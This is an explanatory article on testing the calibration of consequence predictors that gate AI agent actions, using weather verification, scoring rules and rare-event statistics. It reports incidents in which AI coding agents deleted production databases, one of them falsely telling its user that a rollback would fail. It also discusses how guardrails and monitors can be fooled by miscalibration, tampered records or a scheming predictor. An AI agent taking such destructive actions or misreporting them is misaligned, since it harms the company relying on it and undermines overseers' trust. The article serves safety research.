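# How to verify a consequence predictor's forecasts of rare catastrophes

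## What a consequence predictor is and why its rare forecasts are hard to check

A consequence predictor is a model that estimates, before an AI agent acts, how likely the proposed action is to cause a specified harm. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks through actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Developers pair the predictor with a guardrail, a rule that blocks an action when the predicted probability of harm passes a threshold. The guardrail can be no better than the probabilities it receives, and the most important of these concern catastrophes so rare that few people, if any, have seen one. Meteorologists have long faced this problem in verification, their term for judging forecasts by comparing them with what happened.

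### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose an agent looks after a company's computers. A disk is nearly full, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old backups. Before the command runs, the surrounding software sends the consequence predictor the proposal and a description of which machines exist, what the folder holds, and what the agent did earlier that day.

The predictor draws on a world model, a learned or written model of how the world responds to actions. For this action the world model yields a spread of possible futures. In nearly all of them the disk has more room and nothing else happens. In some, another program turns out to need the folder. In a very few, an attacker encrypts the live data a week later and the company discovers that the deleted folder held the only clean copy. The predictor weights each future by its probability and adds up the harm:

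P(harm | situation, action) = Σ P(future | situation, action) × P(harm | future)

Say the sum comes to 1 in 50,000. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 releases the command. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 blocks it, and the agent has to propose something else or ask a person. (Some systems skip the sum and have a neural network estimate the left-hand side directly.)

The world model affects the decision only through that one number. If the real chance of ruin is 1 in 500, the more permissive guardrail lets the command through while working as designed.

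### Designs so far

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme. The system has a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it does not. The verifier checks the AI against the world model, and its guarantee holds relative to that model. This differs from verification in meteorology, which compares forecasts with what happened.

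How useful this is depends on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would give, from a trained black-box simulator near the bottom, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models with a formal proof that they agree with the laws of physics. Models of people, companies and networks will probably have to be learned partly from data, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations". They also calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe inside the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and a thousand steps, that bound is about 90%. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to measure it.

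In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues replace the single world model with many theories, each weighted by how plausible the data make it. They compare these theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the evidence, where one member is right but nobody knows which. Averaging the committee's forecasts can hide that member's warning, so they instead select the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. They use that theory's harm probability as a cautious upper bound. They prove that the bound holds once there is enough data, provided that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory had some weight to begin with. They also report an experiment on a bandit problem, a simulated game of choosing among options with unknown payoffs.

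*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Scientist AI, a later and more ambitious version, as a set of requirements rather than a finished system. Its core, the Predictor, takes a question in ordinary language and returns a probability. A preparatory step separates facts from claims. For example, the sentence "the backups are safe" enters the data as "someone wrote that the backups are safe", and the Predictor has to estimate whether they are safe. Training then pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that results from updating a starting set of beliefs (the prior) on all the data. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens once its answers are in use, because a model that had learned to steer events might distort its forecasts to do so. The podcast host Robert Wiblin,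 summarising an interview with Bengio, compared the Predictor to a weather model with no stake in the weather.

When the Predictor is used as a guardrail, a layer of auditable code queries it for the probability of the harm if the system releases a given output or action, and the probability if the system withholds it. The code blocks the release when the first probability exceeds the second by at least a set threshold, measured in log-odds.

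A third design already runs, on a much narrower question. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained a language model to predict which other components of a software system a proposed code change will break. They collected the training data by making changes, running everything downstream, restoring the system to its earlier state and trying a different change. To get a probability they sample the model several times and count: if a component appears among the breakages in 4 samples out of 16, its break probability is 25%. The agent should protect a component in advance when

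break probability > cost of protecting it ÷ cost of leaving it broken.

The model's F1 score was 0.571 on synthetic systems it had not seen, compared with 0.431 for a method that only follows recorded dependencies. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted breakages that were real with the share of real breakages that were predicted.

Under that rule, the threshold for acting falls as the harm gets worse, and the predictor has the least evidence for forecasts of very low probabilities. If a breakage is twenty times as bad as the burden of preventing it, the threshold is 5%, and a developer can check 5% forecasts against ordinary experience. If the harm is a million times as bad, the threshold is one in a million. Sampling 16 times cannot produce an estimate that small, since the lowest result above zero is 1 in 16.

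Guardrails for general-purpose agents have the same basic design. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict where a computer-using agent's next step will lead. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the language model with a small recurrent network that keeps a running estimate of risk, because running a large model before every action takes a lot of computation. Evidence on how well such forecasts work is mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prediction models on recorded agent runs. The models could miss many of the risky steps and still have fairly high overall accuracy, because most steps are safe. Forecasts further ahead were less reliable.

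They also deliberately corrupted the predictions and found that some of the safety gain remained. An extra check may make an agent more careful regardless of what the check contains. So a drop in accidents after a company installs a guardrail is weak evidence that the guardrail's probabilities are right. Testing that requires comparing the probabilities with outcomes.

### Probability forecasts and how to score them

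A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Tomorrow's weather can neither confirm nor refute that forecast, so *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, treats a single probability forecast as hard to verify and works with sets of forecasts instead. In one of its examples, an invented year has rain on 105 of 365 days. The base rate of rain, which is how often it rains regardless of the forecasts, is therefore 29%.

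Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 10% of the days given 10%, and about 80% of the days given 80%.

Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Someone who announced a 29% chance of rain every morning of that invented year would be perfectly calibrated, but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Such forecasts lack sharpness, the tendency to give probabilities near 0 or 1 rather than close to the base rate. Sharpness alone isn't enough either, because someone who picks 0% or 100% at random also gives sharp forecasts.

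A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. It is proper if the forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when they state the true probability. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, (x − y)², where x is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30%. The average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 0%. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between x and y, it would average 0.42 for stating 30% and only 0.30 for stating 0%, so the forecaster would do best by saying every day that it will not rain. An improper rule of this sort is unsuitable for rare events because it rewards a predictor that never raises an alarm.

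### Wrong by a factor of 100

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misstate probabilities, but it doesn't make errors in the tail (rare and severe outcomes) easy to see. For example, two people might forecast floods for the same town every day for 10,000 days, about 27 years.

| | Stormy days | Calm days |
|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| True chance of a flood | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
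| Anna's forecast | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ben's forecast | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Floods to expect | 100 | 0.9 |

Anna gives the right probability every day. Ben is calibrated on stormy days, when nearly all the floods happen, but his forecasts for calm days are too low by a factor of 100. Anna's expected Brier score is 0.00909, and Ben's is higher by about one part in a million. Chance variation in the number of stormy-day floods typically moves either score by around 8%, so nobody could detect Ben's error from his average score.

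Comparing the two forecasters day by day removes that luck, but there is still about a 41% chance that no calm-day flood happens in the whole 27 years, in which case Ben finishes with the slightly better score. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes Ben more when a calm-day flood does come, but the expected gap between the two forecasters' scores is still only about 1%.

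Suppose the town closes the riverside road whenever the forecast chance of a flood exceeds 1 in 100,000, which is the same kind of rule as a guardrail. Anna's forecasts would close the road on all 9,000 calm days, while Ben's would keep it open on all of them, at ten times the risk the town meant to accept. The two forecasters have nearly the same Brier score, but their forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

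The problem in the example is a general one. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a result for forecasts of severity, where the forecaster gives a whole distribution of possible losses. Under any proper scoring rule, two such forecasts can differ arbitrarily in their tails and still get almost the same expected score. For example, take a distribution in which enormous losses are practically impossible and mix in a one-in-a-billion share of another in which they are not. The expected score barely changes, but at large enough losses only the added share matters, so the mixture's tail behaves like that of the second, more dangerous distribution. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even where a suitable score exists.

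*Forecast verification* points out that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. If an event has a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who always says "never" scores 0.0001, close to the perfect score of 0. The guide's example of a high-quality forecast with little value is clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Similarly, a predictor that puts the chance of catastrophe near zero for every action can score well until a catastrophe happens, but its forecasts have little value.

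### What the Scientist AI guarantee covers

Bengio and colleagues prove a safety theorem for the Scientist AI, but the theorem addresses a different danger, so the predictor's forecasts of rare catastrophes still need checking.

The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if running it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event, compared with a system that never answers, by more than a set limit. The theorem then says that

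probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The theorem is short algebra, but the conclusion depends on a further argument that R and C are both small, which is presented as plausible rather than proved. To bring about a complicated harm, a Predictor would have to understate risk on many separate questions in a coordinated way, and nothing in the training points towards such a pattern. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot harms 100 users through 100 critical turns each, and that the Predictor must understate the risk at every turn. If 1 Predictor in 100 makes any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the share making all of them is 10 to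 the power of minus 20,000.

The argument is reasonable against a scheming Predictor, but its strength depends entirely on how many errors the harm requires, and some catastrophes require only one. In the backup example, a single low forecast is enough, and that has a probability of 1 in 100 under the illustration's assumptions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover harms from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" that stem from too little data or computing power.

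The guarantee is also relative to the posterior rather than the real world, because the theorem classifies Predictors as dangerous using the posterior's own probabilities. Suppose nothing in the training data suggests that deleting this kind of folder could ruin a company, so the posterior puts the risk at 1 in a million when the truth is 1 in 500. A Predictor that reproduces the 1 in a million figure is honest and accurate by the paper's definitions, and the theorem does not count it as dangerous. Whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

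The accuracy results also do not guarantee that the Predictor matches the posterior closely where probabilities are tiny, because they define overconfidence by absolute distance. At a tolerance of 1%, a failure means that the Predictor gives less than 0.5% where the posterior gives more than 1%. If the posterior gives 1 in 1,000 and the Predictor gives 1 in 100,000, the Predictor is wrong by Ben's factor of 100, but this does not count as a failure. If training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on typical questions, failures as defined here become rare at any fixed tolerance. This result covers the general run of questions the system will meet, but a particular trained Predictor may stay overconfident on unusual ones. Each deployment also requires checking or assuming that many individually acceptable releases do not add up to an unacceptable risk.

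This leaves a gap between the Predictor's probability and how often the harm would really occur, though it is not a flaw in the proof. The gap can be measured only with evidence from outside the model, which verification has to supply.

### What weather forecasting can teach

Weather services are the natural place to learn how to verify such forecasts. They issue forecasts every day for stated places and times, and instruments record what happened. Over the years, this builds up the long record of paired forecasts and outcomes that verification needs. Meteorologists have also debated how to judge forecasts of rare events since John Park Finley's tornado forecasts of the 1880s, and the lessons they learned apply directly to consequence predictors. For example, according to *Forecast verification*, pooling unlike cases biases the result towards the most common conditions, such as days without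 severe weather, and error bars are especially important when events are few.

The comparison with weather forecasting has limits. Next January will resemble earlier Januaries closely enough for the record of old forecasts to be evidence about new ones, but an agent may propose an action that no one has taken before, on a system somebody reconfigured last week. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the related point that a model can learn that poor visibility goes with collisions and still not show what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Safety engineers need to know the effects of such changes, including for rare combinations of events.

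Unlike a forecast of rain, a guardrail's forecast also determines whether the action takes place. When the predictor gives a high probability of harm, the guardrail blocks the action, so the highest forecasts, which one would most like to check, have no outcomes to compare them with. Bengio and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring that a released prediction still be the Predictor's answer after the Predictor accounts for the effects of the release, though several predictions may satisfy this condition, or none.

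Finally, the actions that reach the guardrail are not a fair sample. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a planner using a world model to search for good actions can favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An agent that keeps revising its proposals until one passes a guardrail may also favour such actions. The predictor's errors on the actions the agent takes can then be worse than its errors across all forecasts.

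## Defining the catastrophe, the forecast and the record before testing

The people running a test of catastrophe forecasts have to fix the rules for what counts as a catastrophe before they see any outcomes. The result may depend on a single incident, and anyone who writes the rules afterward could choose the result by deciding whether that incident counts. A vague definition does little damage when an event is common, because a few disputed cases make little difference among thousands of clear ones.

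### The running example

This invented example again uses the agent that looks after a company's computers. The agent proposes 1,000,000 actions a year. The catastrophe is permanent loss of customer data within 24 hours of an action. The guardrail blocks any action whose forecast probability of that loss is 0.1% or more.

The guardrail blocks about 2,000 actions a year, with a mean forecast of 1%, and releases the other 998,000, with a mean forecast of one in a million. If the forecasts are right, about 1 of the released actions will cause a loss (998,000 × 0.000001). About 20 of the blocked actions would have caused one (2,000 × 0.01), but the company never learns what those actions would have done.

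The phrase "permanent loss of customer data within 24 hours" still leaves a good deal open. Before the year starts, the company writes down these rules:

| To settle | The company's rule |
|---|---|
| Event | The records of at least 100 customers disappear or become unreadable, and nobody restores them within 30 days |
| Time horizon | The loss begins within 24 hours of the action |
| Default | The agent leaves the systems alone and asks an engineer; a loss counts only if it would not have happened under this default |
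| Cases | Every action that the agent submits to the guardrail during the year, including resubmissions |
| Forecast | The predictor's unrounded probability, saved before the guardrail acts on it |
| Judges | Two engineers who cannot see the forecast, with a third to settle disagreements |

### Wording the event

A real incident shows how two careful judges could disagree. In April 2026, an AI coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the production database and same-volume backups of PocketOS, a software company that serves car rental firms (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). More than 30 hours later, the cloud provider, Railway, could not confirm that recovery was possible, according to the AI Incident Database. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then restored the data from off-site backups, apparently in full.

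Someone who checked after 24 hours would have recorded a loss that someone checking a week later would not have found. The company's rules avoid this by counting a loss only if it begins within 24 hours and rescuers do not reverse it within 30 days, though this means no result is final for a month. The minimum of 100 customers covers cases where restoration is nearly complete.

People who write questions for forecasting tournaments face the same problem. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, each question comes with the exact event, the source of measurement, the date of the forecast and the date when the question will be settled. Even the forecasting website Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). They built an automated question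 writer, and an expert who checked 100 of its questions by hand annulled three, each time because the required data were unavailable. So the company should also check that its source of evidence will be available when the judges need it.

Verbal forecasts are even harder to judge. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) discusses the European avalanche danger scale, whose "high" level means in part that a skier is "likely" to trigger an avalanche on "many" steep slopes. The paper concludes that verifying such regional forecasts is extremely complex and may be impossible. A predictor's forecast of "high risk" would be similarly hard to verify.

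The predictor needs the same written definition as the judges. The Scientist AI's Predictor can consider several readings of the designers' wording, so that the guardrail errs on the side of caution. That may suit a guardrail, but it makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose a predictor gives equal weight to two readings of "permanent loss". It puts the probability at 1 in 10,000 if the phrase means "unavailable after 24 hours", and at 1 in a million if it means "never recovered". Its answer is then about 1 in 20,000, which is not its estimate under either reading.

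The time horizon also limits what the test can show. In the earlier example of the deleted backups, the attacker struck a week after the deletion, so under a 24-hour horizon the deletion counts as harmless. A longer horizon would include the attack, but results would take longer to arrive and the judges would have more possible causes to tell apart.

### Cases and stored forecasts

The company has to define its cases by what it knows when the agent submits an action. In April 2009, two smaller shocks preceded an earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, by a few hours. The earthquake killed more than 300 people. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) notes that "foreshock" is a strictly retrospective label, because nobody can apply it until the main shock has happened. Testing an alarm only on foreshocks would therefore use knowledge that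 no forecaster had at the time. The company would make the same mistake if it tested its predictor only on actions whose results had shown them to be dangerous.

For the same reason, it has to save each forecast when it is made, along with the proposed action, the information the predictor received and the predictor's version. Rerunning the predictor later is no substitute, because a newer version may have trained on reports of the incident it is supposed to forecast. Rounding can also ruin the record, since 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 both become 0.0000 at four decimal places.

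### Which action caused the loss

The agent proposes about 2,740 actions a day, so thousands of them will fall within 24 hours of any loss of data. If the judges counted every one of those actions as harmful, they would record a single loss as more than 2,700 harms. They therefore have to ask whether the loss would have happened if the agent had followed the default instead.

Without that condition, a forecast of one in a million might be impossible to justify. Suppose the company would lose its customer data to fire or burglary once a century even if it had no agent. The chance of such a loss in any 24 hours is then about 1 in 36,500, or 27 times the mean forecast for released actions.

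Doing nothing by default can also be dangerous. If the agent leaves a full disk alone, the customer database may fail. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. They write that when withholding an answer carries its own risks, the threshold needs separate analysis and an agent needs a conservative fallback action.

### Absolute thresholds and log-odds

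The guardrail in the running example compares one probability with a fixed limit of 0.1%. The Scientist AI guardrail instead limits the rise in log-odds from p₀, the probability of the harm from any cause if the system withholds the action, to p₁, the probability if the system releases it:

ln[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

When both probabilities are tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and the expression reduces to ln(p₁ ÷ p₀). Near zero, then, the rule tests a ratio. Going from one in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds ln 10, or about 2.3, and so does going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, although the second step adds a hundred times as many harms. With a log-odds limit of 2, chosen here for illustration, the two kinds of rule can reach opposite decisions:

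| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance if released | Rise in log-odds | Extra harms per million such actions | 0.1% rule | Log-odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 9 | Releases | Blocks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 10,000 | Blocks | Blocks |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 0.7 | 5,000 | Blocks | Releases |

Earthquake forecasting is an example of the first row. Jordan (2013), in *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting*, writes that a short-term forecast can rise to 1,000 times the long-term one, an increase of 6.9 in log-odds. Yet the probability of a large earthquake over the following days or weeks rarely exceeds a few percent, and civil protection agencies have been cautious about acting on such forecasts. The difference p₁ − p₀ matters to a company that wants to limit the number of losses, because these differences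 add up. A limit on the change in log-odds keeps the difference small only where p₀ is small.

The two rules also require different kinds of accuracy from the predictor. If a forecast is 1 in a million when the truth is 1 in 100,000, the 0.1% rule still leads to the right decision. The log-odds rule may not, because it depends on an accurate ratio of p₁ to p₀, however small they are. An error distorts that ratio unless it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Such errors are hard to find from outcomes, because each case shows what followed from releasing the action or from withholding it, never both.

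Log-odds also become minus infinity when the probability is zero. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by clipping, which means replacing any probability below a small floor with the floor itself (and treating probabilities near 1 in the same way). They don't specify the floor's value. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, an action that raises the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 20,000 shows no rise, though it makes the harm fifty times as likely. If all 998,000 released actions had true risks just under that floor, they would cause about 100 losses a year, and the rule would treat each action as adding no risk. The floor therefore has to be well below the smallest probability that matters, and the company should store the unclipped values.

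### Harm that happens and harm on record

The first evidence after an incident can suggest a permanent loss that did not happen, and the agent that took the action is an unreliable source on its effects. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). At PocketOS, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, although off-site copies still existed.

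The opposite error, a loss that never enters the record, is harder to catch. In their 2024 paper on cautious theories, Bengio and colleagues explain how it could mislead a predictor that learns from data. They imagine two theories that differ only in whether a harm entry of 1 in the data means that harm has occurred or that the recording process has registered harm.

As long as recording works, the two theories fit every observation equally well, so no amount of data changes the odds between them. When recording fails, the data fit the second theory better. Suppose the odds start even and the log then misses a loss. If that blank entry had a probability of 1% under the first theory and 99% under the second, the odds move to 99 to 1 in favour of the second, and the predictor has learned to forecast the log.

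The proposed remedy is to keep every theory whose share of the plausibility exceeds a small threshold and to act on the most alarming one. If the threshold is low enough, both theories will very probably remain under consideration until recording first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the record as a harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt. The remedy doesn't help when losses go unrecorded for innocent reasons, such as a broken sensor. If half of all losses are missing from the log, a predictor whose forecasts are half the true probabilities will look perfectly calibrated.

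The company therefore needs a record that the agent cannot alter, and human judges cannot produce all of it. An expert working for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes to settle a question. At that pace, a million actions would take more than 200,000 hours. Their automated judges were faster, but in the sample of 100 they gave one "yes" that should have been "no". At that error rate, they would record about 10,000 false losses among the 998,000 released actions, alongside the 1 real loss expected from the forecasts.

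The company can automatically compare its customer records with a protected off-site list every day and have engineers investigate every discrepancy. To estimate how many losses the comparison misses, the company can delete the records of dummy customers and count how many of those deletions the comparison catches.

The engineers should come from different teams, because agreement between similar judges partly reflects shared habits. Bosse and colleagues ran three copies of an AI judge, two with the same prompt and one with a different prompt. The two with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third on at least 100.

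Some cases will remain unclear. *CruxBench* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, instructs its AI judge to mark a question as unresolvable if the evidence is missing or contradictory, or if the event has no reliable time. That is sensible for questions about the news, but a serious failure of a company's computers may destroy the logs needed to prove it happened. Dropping unclear cases could then remove the catastrophes from the test. It is safer to keep unclear cases in a separate category and calculate the results twice, once counting all of them as losses and once counting none.

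### One fault, a thousand actions

Suppose the backup system stops working in March and nobody notices. Over the next few weeks the agent deletes a thousand files that the company could normally have restored. If those deletions turn out to be losses, the record gains a thousand harmful actions, but they are evidence of only one fault.

Dependence of this kind changes how much we can learn from a year's record, even when the average risk is the same. If each released action independently has a one in a million chance of causing a loss, and the company averages about one loss a year, it gets through about 37% of years without any. Suppose instead that the only danger is a fault that strikes in one year out of 1,000 and causes 1,000 losses. The average is the same, but 99.9% of years have no losses, so we can learn almost nothing about the risk from a year without losses.

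The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, treats a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent of one another. It also defines exposure time as the time between one confirmation that a part is working and the next.

The company can use both ideas by grouping all the actions that relied on the same backup system between two successful restoration tests, unless someone can show that their risks were separate. If it tests its only backup system once a week, its million actions may amount to 52 groups.

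### From one action to a whole year

An avalanche is rare on any one slope but may be almost certain somewhere in a large enough region, a problem Ebert and Milne call the scope challenge. A forecast therefore has to state the area and the number of actions it covers. A one-in-a-million risk of loss per action gives a 63% chance of at least one loss over 998,000 independent actions.

The 0.1% threshold does not prevent this. If every released action had a true risk just below the threshold, the company would suffer nearly 1,000 losses a year even if the guardrail applied its rule correctly every time. In a simulated game in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one guardrail knew the true probability of harm for every action, yet with a threshold of 10% per action, games still often ended in harm. If each action carried a risk of exactly 10%, a full game of 25 actions would have a 93%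 chance of ending in harm.

To avoid this, one can start from an acceptable total risk and divide it. The FAA's guidance describes how British regulators did this for Concorde. They wanted the aircraft's systems to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed the systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, so they allowed each kind of failure a rate of one per billion flight hours. If the company accepts a 1% chance of losing customer data in a year, the average released action can carry a risk of only about 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the present mean forecast.

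Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment of the Scientist AI, and suggest dividing it among releases through a fixed threshold or a running budget. A running budget adds up the forecasts as the agent works, and the guardrail becomes stricter as the total nears the limit. This works only if the smallest forecasts are right on average. If they are too low by a factor of 100, actions that use up a yearly budget of 1% will cause an average of one loss a year.

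## How many forecasts are needed and what zero catastrophes show

If the company in the running example goes a year without permanently losing customer data, that record puts an upper limit on the risk, though a rather high one. It is weaker evidence about the predictor, because managers would expect few or no losses whether they believed a forecast of one in a million or one in a billion.

### The bound from a clean record

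Suppose every released action has the same probability p of causing a loss, and the actions are independent. The chance that n actions pass without a loss is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give such a clean record a chance of only 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this happens when np is 3, so

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The company releases 998,000 actions a year, so one clean year rules out risks above about 3 in a million per action. Smaller risks take longer to rule out:

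| Risk per action to rule out | Where the figure comes from | Clean actions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The guardrail's threshold | 3,000 | About a day |
| 1 in 1 million | The mean forecast for released actions | 3 million | 3 years |
| 1 in 100 million | The average risk that fits a 1% yearly limit | 300 million | 300 years |

Whatever the true risk, a company that calculates its 95% bound this way will state one that is too low at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the risk is below the bound, because that probability depends on what the company believed about the risk beforehand.

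A good system can easily fail a test that allows no losses. If the true risk is one in a million per action, the chance of completing 3 million actions without a loss is 5%. A system ten times safer has only a 74% chance of passing, and a system would need a risk of about 1 in 58 million per action to have a 95% chance.

A short test is also weak evidence about a long deployment. After n clean test cases, the bound allows as many as 3N ÷ n events in the next N cases. So if the company tests 10,000 actions before release and sees no loss, it could still suffer about 300 losses in the first year. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) reproduced this problem in their experiments for *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. They mixed dangerous tasks into ordinary ones at a rate so low that a small evaluation set usually contained none, while a deployment-sized set contained about three.

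### Comparing the total forecast with the total count

The rule of three makes no use of the forecasts. To test the predictor, the company adds up its forecasts for all the released actions, which gives the number of losses to expect if the forecasts are right. In the running example the total is about 1 a year. When many independent events each have a small probability, their count closely follows a Poisson distribution:

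P(k losses) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

where λ is the expected count. The individual forecasts don't have to be equal. Because the guardrail releases only actions with forecasts below 0.1%, a standard inequality due to the mathematician Lucien Le Cam keeps the error from this approximation below 0.001.

With λ at 1, the chance of no losses is 37%, and the chance of exactly one is also 37%. The chance of four or more is 1.9%. The company can therefore decide in advance to reject the forecasts as too low if it sees at least four losses, and it will wrongly reject a sound predictor in about one year out of 50. (Rejecting at three would raise that to 8%.) If the true risk is ten times the forecast, the count averages 10, and the chance of at least four losses is 99%. If the true risk is only twice the forecast, the chance is 14%. Smaller errors take more years to find:

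| Years of data | Losses expected | Reject at | Chance of rejecting correct forecasts | Chance of catching a twofold understatement | Chance of catching a tenfold understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 or more | 1.9% | 14% | 99% |
| 3 | 3 | 7 or more | 3.4% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 or more | 3.2% | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 16 or more | 4.9% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

An understatement by a factor of two would double the company's losses, and it takes ten years to have a good chance of noticing.

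The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 37% if the forecasts are right, 14% if the true risk is twice the forecast, 5% if it is three times, and about 1 in 22,000 if it is ten times. Such a year is therefore strong evidence against a tenfold understatement, but it does not rule out a threefold one.

A clean year also favours whichever predictor gives the lower forecasts, just as a run without calm-day floods favoured Ben over Anna. If a rival predictor gave every released action a one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophe, a clean year would favour it by a factor of 2.7, although its forecasts would be 1,000 times lower.

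A single loss can be enough to reject very low forecasts. If the predictor's mean forecast were 1 in 100 million, to fit the 1% yearly limit, the company would expect 0.01 losses a year. Accurate forecasts would then mean only about a 1% chance of a loss in the first year, so the company could reject them if one occurred. But if the true risk were 1 in a million, 100 times the forecast, the company would still have a 37% chance of seeing no loss in the first year. It would need three years for a 95% chance of detecting the error.

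Errors can also cancel in the total, since the forecasts might be too high for file deletions and too low for database changes. The company can test different kinds of action separately, provided that it chooses the kinds beforehand, but each test then covers fewer expected losses. With ten equally risky kinds, the company expects 0.1 losses a year from each. If it rejects the forecasts for any kind with two or more losses in a year, the ten tests together have just under a 5% chance of rejecting accurate forecasts. If the forecasts understate the risk of one kind tenfold, the test for that kind has only a 26% chance of detecting the error in a year.

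### Checking the results before the end

These calculations assume that the company fixes the length of the test in advance. If it instead restarts the count after every loss and announces success once it has 3 million clean actions in a row, the result is not evidence of low risk. Even if the true risk is one in a million, each attempt has a 5% chance of getting that far, so a company that keeps restarting is certain to succeed eventually.

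In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the chance that an AI system's next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often a developer checks it. If no catastrophe has happened so far, and the testers would count one as a new kind of failure, the bound also applies to the chance of a catastrophe in the next session.

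The method relies on an imagined gambler, who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. Each session multiplies the capital by

1 + s × (u − x)

where x is 1 if the session contains a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and s is a stake between 0 and 1. As long as the true chance is u or more, these bets are at best fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below u. With a stake of 1 and no new failures, the gambler needs about 3 ÷ u sessions, which is the rule of three again. One new failure would wipe out nearly all the capital at that stake, so Li and colleagues average over many stakes and many starting times.

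A test of the method used about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Thirty would have been enough if nothing new had turned up, so many of the sessions were needed to get through the more common failures. Replacing most of the careful labelling with a cheaper automatic judge cut the number of careful labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The guarantee requires independent sessions drawn from the same mix of tasks as the real deployment, or from a mix that differs from it in a known way. No valid method could certify at 95% confidence that the chance is below one in a million with fewer than about 3 million sessions.

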